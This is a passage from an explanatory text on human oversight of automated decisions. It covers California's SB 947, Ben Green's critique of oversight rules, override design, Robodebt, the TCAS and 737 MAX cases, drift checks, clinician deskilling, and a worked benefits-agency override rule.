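The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have rules for particular decisions. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, the Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

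If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system, and include contact details for someone who can explain more. The employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

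Corroboration can be weaker than it sounds because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded only 40 parcels an hour. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the same figure and may consider the recommendation confirmed, even if the scanner was broken. Checking the original data can still expose a copying error, like the false zeros in the child-welfare scores, but talking to the packer's supervisor would be a better test.

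The Act also does not define "primarily", so employers and courts will have to decide what counts as relying primarily on an automated system. Employers still have a strong reason to keep good records, because once the other side in an enforcement proceeding shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages themselves, as the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but the final Act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

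Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to the notification duties it imposed on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 therefore does not protect an applicant whom an algorithm rejects, although California's privacy rules on automated decisions may apply.

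California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 bars health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make that judgement. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Another California law, from 2026, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

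SB 947 requires a reviewer to check whether there is support for a conclusion the system has already reached. The insurance laws require the doctor to reach her own conclusion, which makes it harder to justify simply agreeing with the system. They also focus on refusals. Arizona's law, for instance, requires a doctor to review refusals but not approvals. Refusing a claim therefore takes a doctor's time that approving it may not, which partly offsets the insurer's financial interest in refusing. Requiring review only for refusals also makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it, although the requirement applies to every refusal, including those the algorithm gets right.

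### Reasons, a hearing and someone who answers for the decision

None of these laws requires the person to be more accurate than the algorithm. Accuracy is one reason to involve a person, but three other reasons would apply even if the algorithm were more accurate.

People who lose something important are owed reasons. If a dental school tells Jones that it rejected him because of his chemistry grade, he can check the grade, retake the course or argue that chemistry should count for less. He can do none of this if the school tells him only that his predicted success was 41%. The Court of Justice of the EU strengthened the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that a company that uses automated scoring must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complicated formula is not enough.

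But this argument supports explainable decisions more than human ones. With a points system, Jones can see exactly how much each fact counted. A committee may not know why it decided as it did, and the reasons it gives afterwards may not be the real ones. Dawes's university adopted its fellowship points system for much the same reason. The argument does count against using a complex model that nobody can explain, at least for decisions as serious as a dismissal.

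People should also be able to speak before they lose a job or their liberty. The packer may know that her scanner was broken, but the form has no field for that. A hearing can bring out such information. It also shows her respect, because someone listens to her and treats her objection as worth answering, even if the result stays the same. A language model can read her statement and might weigh it well, but she could reasonably feel that nobody had heard her.

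However, having a human decision-maker does not guarantee that people will be heard. The bail judges who usually decided before the hearing gave defendants little chance to persuade them.

Finally, someone should have to answer for the decision. Employers can discipline a manager, lawyers can question her in court and voters can remove an elected judge, but nobody can do these things to a model. However, it is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she could control. Responsibility for a faulty model therefore belongs with the director who bought it rather than with a clerk who has four minutes per case and needs permission to disagree. In line with this, the GDPR places its main duties on the organisation that controls the data, not on the employee who uses the model.

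These arguments can justify accepting some loss of accuracy, and a legislature that relies on them should state how much. Some people would accept the extra misconduct that the bail judges' overrides caused if the judges listened and gave reasons, but it is a lot to accept if they do neither.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that rules requiring human oversight often do harm. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by computer, some insist that staff keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. Green's first claim is that the policies depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which, according to the evidence, they mostly cannot do.

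His second claim, which follows from the first, is that requiring oversight that does not work makes flawed tools seem acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a model that wrongly labels one honest claimant in ten as a likely fraudster. Nobody would let that model stop payments by itself, but it seems acceptable once the agency promises that an officer will review each case. If the officer then catches only a few of the mistakes, the agency has adopted a tool it could not have defended without that promise, and most of the wrongly labelled claimants still lose their payments.

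The rule also changes who gets the blame. When a claimant complains, the vendor can say that its model only made a recommendation, and the agency can say that an officer made the final decision. The officer takes the blame because her name is on the letter, even though she had neither the time nor the information to correct the model. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

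Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. He does not conclude that they should let the algorithm decide alone. The public would review the agency's justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The benefits agency, for example, would have to test its officers on cases with known errors before it bought the model. If they caught one mistake in five, their review would not count as a safeguard.

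The argument about blame is convincing. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, because the child-welfare staff and the buyers of car parts did correct their algorithms when they had information that the algorithms lacked. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, since a test would show which staff can make such corrections. Tschiatschek and colleagues, who consider the organisation's side, reach the compatible conclusion that the person with the final say needs suitable explanations and a clearly defined role, and that merely including her does not make a system ethical.

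The newer laws only partly address Green's criticism. The AI Act makes the builder and the user of a system responsible for workable oversight, and California's Act bars employers from dismissing a worker based on output that the reviewer could not corroborate. But neither requires the organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

### Appeals and audits instead of approval

If having a person approve each case often achieves little, an organisation might do better to let the algorithm decide and have people hear appeals and audit the results. Britain's new rules allow this for many decisions.

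Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly. The agency can have an officer spend 10 minutes on each refusal before it takes effect, in which case she spots a fifth of the wrong ones. Or it can let the refusals take effect and have an officer spend an hour on each appeal with the claimant present, in which case he spots four fifths of the wrong refusals that are appealed. Assume in both cases that nobody reverses a correct refusal and that 5% of correctly refused claimants appeal.

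| Arrangement | Staff time | Wrong refusals corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reviews every refusal | 167 hours | 20 | 8.3 |
| Appeals, if 10% of wrongly refused people appeal | 55 hours | 8 | 6.9 |
| Appeals, if 50% of wrongly refused people appeal | 95 hours | 40 | 2.4 |

Appeals use time well because claimants pick out the doubtful cases and bring facts that are not in the file. They also give claimants a real hearing. But if few people appeal, most mistakes stand, and the people who do not appeal may be those who are ill, read the language poorly or cannot afford advice. An agency that relies on appeals therefore has to tell people plainly that it refused their claim by computer, why, and how to object.

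Appeals can also reveal an algorithm's wrongful refusals but not its wrongful approvals, because nobody appeals against getting a loan they should have been refused. An organisation that learns only from appeals will therefore adjust its algorithm to approve more and more applicants, even if it already approves too many.

An audit can find errors in both directions and patterns that no single case shows. A doctor looking at one patient at a time could not have seen the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found by comparing thousands of patients. However, an audit does not give individuals a hearing, and it can do little if the organisation chooses the auditor and controls the data.

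Appeals, audits and a public review before adoption can together meet most of the demands for reasons, a hearing and someone accountable for the result. They may do so better than routine human approval, because the accountable person is then the official who chose the tool and can change or withdraw it. The case for them is strongest when the organisation can correct a mistake, as when an agency back-pays a benefit it wrongly refused.

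Appeals and audits are a much weaker safeguard when the harm comes before the review. A defendant who wins his appeal after three weeks in jail may already have lost his job, and an audit cannot undo his detention. In such cases, someone with the time and authority to disagree with the algorithm should hear the person affected before the decision takes effect.

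## Deciding when people keep the power to override

Even where the law requires an organisation to involve a person, the organisation usually has to decide how freely that person may override the algorithm. A right to override helps only if the person can sometimes tell that the algorithm is wrong and act in time.

### When override is worth keeping

Five conditions favour override, and an organisation can look for evidence of each in its own cases.

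| Condition | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|
| The target leaves out something that matters | The people responsible for the policy list their aims, and the target does not measure one of them. Overridden cases turn out better on that aim. |
| Circumstances have changed since training | Recent cases look different from the training data, or the algorithm makes more mistakes on them. |
| Staff have useful private information | Their past overrides did more good than harm, or they could tell apart cases that looked identical to the algorithm. |
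| An uncorrected mistake is grave or irreversible | The organisation follows up past mistakes and finds that appeals or repayments came too late to undo the harm. |
| Staff have the time and competence to judge | Staff catch most of the known mistakes that the organisation plants in their normal workload. |

There is reason to expect that a person could improve on the algorithm if it omits an aim, if circumstances have changed, or if the person has information it lacks. Any one of these is enough to justify keeping the power to override, but only if staff also have the time and competence to act on it.

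The more serious a mistake would be, the more important it is to choose the better decision-maker, whether that is a person or an algorithm. Seriousness alone is therefore not a reason to leave the decision to a person, although people often cite it as one. If judges' overrides increase misconduct, the seriousness of crime is a reason to restrict those overrides. Seriousness does support giving people the power to delay an irreversible step, such as cutting off someone's income, because a short delay usually does much less harm than a wrongful cut.

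Overriding the algorithm can also be the wrong way to fix a real problem. If the algorithm's target leaves out the same thing in every case, changing the target is better than relying on each officer to correct for it. If the road outside a shop closes for a year, the manager should override this week's bread order, but somebody should also update the model.

### When the algorithm should have the last word

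The case for a final algorithmic decision rests on different evidence:

- The algorithm makes fewer costly mistakes than staff who have its advice, on the organisation's own recent cases.
- Overrides do more harm than good, even when the organisation looks separately at each direction and reason.
- Mistakes are small, or people who suffer from them do appeal and get a quick correction.
- A person would have no time to judge.
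- Several people are safe only if they all follow the same instructions.

Many organisations never recorded their overrides, so they have no evidence of whether people or the algorithm decide better. They may not get it by waiting. Chen and colleagues describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person can override an algorithm but never deliberately tests it, and so may never learn which of them is better. If mistakes do little harm, the organisation can ignore some overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did. If mistakes could be serious, it is safer to let people keep the power to stop a harmful action while the organisation collects the evidence.

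### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

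Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights without a job and correctly reports no income for them. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

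Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The public inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

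IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that one lawyer summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is partly right, because an officer who phoned the student and looked at her payslips would have seen that she owed nothing. The case for letting people override the algorithm was strong because the claimants had decisive private information and the mistakes were grave.

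But an officer ordered to accept the average would have approved the debt. Later versions of the scheme involved staff more, according to BTW Media, though the government kept using averages. The formula was wrong for everyone with irregular earnings, and the debts it produced had no legal basis. Stopping the scheme would have been much better than correcting the debts one at a time.

People had good reason to stop Robodebt early. The social services department raised the need for a change in the law in January and February 2015, before the scheme began, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

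The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) addresses both failures. For individuals, it recommends a clear path to review and no debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. For whole systems, it recommends publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, and requiring managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff.

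### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger plane and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried an automatic collision warning system, TCAS. The TCAS units in two planes coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes the sequence of events in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

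An air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb, while the TCAS on a DHL plane instructed its crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both planes descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

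The Russian crew trusted the controller, who had the worse information. He was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart. His visual collision alert was switched off for maintenance, and his telephones did not work. He told the crew that the other plane was to their right when it was to their left.

Each crew was following its training. The manual for the Russian plane put the controller's instructions first, while the DHL crew had learned to put TCAS first. The designers of TCAS had assumed that no crew would do the opposite of its instructions. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other didn't. The planes would have moved apart if both crews had followed it. If both had ignored it, the DHL plane might have stayed level while the other descended.

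In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) sets out the new rules. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller contradicts it or they think they can see the other plane. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the instruction. The only exception is when following it would endanger their own plane. Warnings of a stall or of the ground ahead take priority over TCAS.

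The agency was also responding to a near-collision over Japan in 2001. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, and its captain kept descending after TCAS told him to climb. The planes passed about 135 metres apart. Investigators calculated that the vertical gap would have been about 1,600 feet (490 metres) if he had climbed.

The captain said he was afraid that climbing would stall the plane. The investigators estimated that he had enough speed to gain some height. A narrow safety exception is still sensible, but his mistake shows how easily a person under pressure can believe it applies.

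The rules now give people less freedom than before to override TCAS, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, even though a mid-air collision is among the gravest mistakes possible. Pilots have only seconds to react, TCAS gets faster and more accurate data than the controller's radar, and the other crew's safety depends on them following its instructions. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they have almost no right to choose a different one.

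### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX also had only seconds, but they needed more power to override. Boeing had given the plane a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if it seemed too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

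The pilots had two ways to resist. They could raise the nose with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain raised the nose this way more than 20 times. The pilots could also cut power to the motor that MCAS used. A different crew had done so the day before on the same Lion Air plane, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely.

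Finding the right response among several alarms was hard, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The formal power to override was therefore not enough, because pilots also had to recognise the fault, know which switch would stop the system and be able to fly the plane without it. Before the plane returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time it points too high, and never so far that pilots cannot pull it back up. Pilots also have to train for the fault in a simulator.

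TCAS and MCAS differ mainly in what their designers had checked. Pilots should follow TCAS because it uses good data and every crew trains to follow it, whereas MCAS acted on one unchecked sensor reading. Lack of time is a reason to automate a decision only if the system is reliable when its inputs fail.

### Designing the right to override

An organisation that lets people override an algorithm must decide who may do so, in which direction, how often, with what explanation, and with whose approval. It must also decide who can stop the whole system.

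The best person to override the algorithm is usually the one who has information it lacks. In child protection, that is the worker who took the call, not a manager who sees only the file. Few individuals have enough recorded outcomes to prove their skill, so granting the right by role and type of case is more practical. For example, the car-parts retailer could let its buyers override the algorithm on new products but not on established ones.

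Limiting overrides to one direction makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. A hospital might let doctors add a heart attack test that the algorithm didn't recommend, but not cancel one that it did. The drawback is that overrides can then only increase testing, so the hospital has to check that it can afford the extra tests.

An organization can limit the size of each override or the number of overrides. Letting staff make small adjustments may be enough to make them accept an algorithm, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, and the size limit also reduces the damage from a bad adjustment. A quota encourages people to save their overrides for the clearest cases. But if a data feed breaks and hundreds of recommendations are wrong, a strict quota stops staff from correcting them all. It is safer to let staff exceed the quota and have somebody check the algorithm when they do.

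Asking for a written reason for each override makes people think and lets the organisation compare the results of different kinds of override. But if only overrides require a reason, a busy officer can save time by agreeing with the algorithm. For serious decisions, the organisation should ask for a line of explanation whether the officer agrees or overrides. It should also promise not to discipline anyone merely because a well-reasoned override turned out badly. Otherwise staff may follow the algorithm to protect themselves, as the Kentucky judges seem to have done.

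A second reviewer can turn overrides from a net harm into a net benefit. Suppose an officer proposes 100 overrides, of which 40 would correct a mistake and 60 would spoil a right answer. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she does more harm than good. A colleague who approves 80% of the good overrides and 40% of the bad ones lets through 32 corrections and 24 mistakes, a small net gain. This works only if the colleague forms his own view before he sees hers. If he approves everything, the organisation pays a second person without changing any decisions. Requiring approval can also discourage people from proposing good overrides, so it is most useful for overrides in the direction where a mistake does more harm.

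The organisation also has to decide how many cases people should review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting a target for the reliability of the person and the AI together, finding the policy that meets it with the least human review, and then testing that policy on new cases. The researchers tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% under the same kind of policy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up giving its clinicians about a third more cases to review.

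Finally, someone needs the power to stop the system for everybody. That person's budget and reputation should not depend on keeping it running, and the organisation should write down in advance what would trigger a stop. After the first 737 MAX crash, airlines kept flying the plane for more than four months, until a second crash led regulators to ground it.

### Keeping the rule up to date

Cases change over time, so an algorithm that deserved the last word last year may not deserve it now. Engineers call this *drift*. The simplest check is to compare the number of mistakes with the number that earlier tests predicted. If a share *p* of decisions was wrong in testing, then among *n* new decisions

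*z* = (mistakes found − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

shows how unusual the new number is. Suppose 10% of decisions were wrong in testing, and a check of 1,000 new ones finds 130 mistakes instead of 100. Then *z* is 30 ÷ 9.5 = 3.2, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand checks. The algorithm has probably got worse.

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so the organisation should also watch for changes in the algorithm's inputs and in how often people override it. A sudden rise in overrides, in claimants with several jobs, or in zeros like those in the child-welfare scores can reveal a problem before any outcome does.

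People who check a random sample of automated cases should judge each case before seeing the algorithm's answer. If they find no mistakes in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If a mistake could ruin someone's life, 1% may still be too high, and showing that the rate is lower requires a larger sample.

An organisation should also use these results to decide who keeps the right to override. It can set the break-even success rate in advance, review the results twice a year, and withdraw the right for any type of case in which overrides clearly fall short of that rate. Where overrides clearly exceed it, the organisation can widen the right, starting with a trial. It should repeat the review whenever it replaces the algorithm. Airlines do something similar by monitoring how crews respond to TCAS instructions, and IATA, their trade association, recommends that they routinely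 use flight data to do so.

### Loss of skill

People can also lose the skill that justified their right to override. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. An operator who rarely does the task gets worse at it, and then has to take over when the task is hardest.

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021, and after that the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre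 after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

The main measure was how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They found one in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

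The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, covered only short periods in one country, and cannot rule out seasonal changes or other differences between the patients. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

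It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have paid less attention. The researchers suggest that people used to AI can become less motivated and less focused without it, according to Scientific American. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and then test them all without it.

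Even if the drop is real, hospitals may still have good reason to use the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the AI and lose 6 without it, a hospital's overall detection rate rises when it uses the AI in more than about 43% of examinations. That threshold may be higher, since *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the AI's benefit. The loss matters most to hospitals that use the AI only on some days or rely on doctors to notice when it fails.

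Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that nobody has an established solution. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest rotating the people who oversee AI systems, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them ways to preserve their skills. These proposals are untested. A simple option is to have staff decide a random sample of cases before they see the algorithm's recommendation. That gives them practice and lets the organisation measure whether they are getting worse.

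### A benefits agency's override rule

Here is an invented example that applies all of this. A benefits agency uses an algorithm to compare the income claimants reported each fortnight with their employers' payroll records. Each month the algorithm examines 10,000 mismatches and recommends claiming a debt in 2,000 and closing the other 8,000. In tests, 10% of the recommended debts were wrong, and 3% of the cases recommended for closure involved a real debt. The agency's lawyers have confirmed that the calculation method is lawful. Its board considers claiming a wrongful debt four times as bad as failing to collect a real one.

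*Does the target leave something out?* The algorithm predicts whether a full investigation would find an overpayment. It leaves out hardship, which affects how fast someone can repay a debt but not whether they owe it. The agency therefore has a separate team handle hardship instead of letting officers cancel correct debts out of sympathy.

*Have circumstances changed?* Not yet, but the limit on what claimants may earn will change in April. The agency will investigate 500 cases under the new limit before it lets the algorithm recommend debts in such cases.

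*Do staff have useful private information?* In a trial, officers phoned the claimants in 600 cases where the algorithm had recommended a debt. Investigators who did not know the officers' decisions then examined all 600 cases and found 60 wrong debts. The officers had cancelled 75 debts, including 45 of the wrong ones, a success rate of 60%. The break-even rate for cancelling a debt is 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%, so these overrides were well worth making.

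The officers also examined 600 cases that the algorithm had closed and claimed a debt in 40 of them. Only 10 of those debts were real, a success rate of 25%. The break-even rate for this kind of override is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%, so these overrides did far more harm than good.

*Is a mistake grave or irreversible?* A claimant who pays a debt she doesn't owe may have to borrow or miss her rent, and a later refund will not undo that. The agency can prevent most of the harm by not collecting while she disputes the debt. If the agency wrongly closes a case, it loses money but harms no claimant.

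*Do staff have the time and competence?* The calls took 20 minutes on average, so 2,000 a month will take 667 hours, and the six officers have 720 hours a month between them. At that pace, officers caught three quarters of the wrong debts in the trial.

The agency therefore lets the algorithm close cases finally and leaves debts to people. It adopts this rule:

1. The algorithm may close a case without approval. Each month, investigators check 300 closed cases at random.
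2. Only an officer may issue a debt. She must first give the claimant a chance to explain. If the claimant does not reply, the officer checks the figures with the employer and does not treat silence as proof.
3. An officer may cancel or reduce a debt that the algorithm recommends. She may not create or increase one.
4. The officer chooses a reason from a short list and adds one sentence, whether she confirms the debt or cancels it.
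5. A cancellation needs no approval. For any debt above $5,000, a second officer must reach the same conclusion before he sees the first officer's view.
6. The agency collects nothing while a claimant disputes a debt.
7. The head of internal audit suspends all new debts if officers cancel more than a fifth of the recommended debts in any week. Any officer may report a suspected fault to him, and he must reply within two working days.
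8. The agency retests the algorithm if the monthly check finds more than 15 missed debts among the 300 closed cases.
9. Investigators check one in ten cancelled debts at random. Every six months, the agency withdraws the right to cancel for any reason whose success rate is clearly below 20%.
10. Each officer decides one case in 20 before she sees the algorithm's recommendation.

The thresholds allow for chance variation. Officers normally cancel about one in eight recommended debts, so cancelling one in five in a week would suggest a fault. The monthly check should find about nine missed debts, and chance alone would produce more than 15 in only about one month in fifty.

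If the officers do as well as they did in the trial, they will cancel 150 of the 200 wrongful debts each month, along with 100 real ones. By the board's weights, the benefit is 150 × 4 = 600 and the harm is 100. The 50 people whose wrongful debts are not cancelled can appeal before they pay anything.

A more accurate algorithm would change the result. Suppose only 1% of the debts it recommends are wrong, and officers still cancel three quarters of those and the same share of correct ones as before. Each month they would cancel 15 wrongful debts and 110 real ones, so 12% of their cancellations would be right, which is below the break-even rate. The agency should still phone claimants, because people are owed a hearing, but it should let officers cancel a debt only on firm evidence, such as a payslip.
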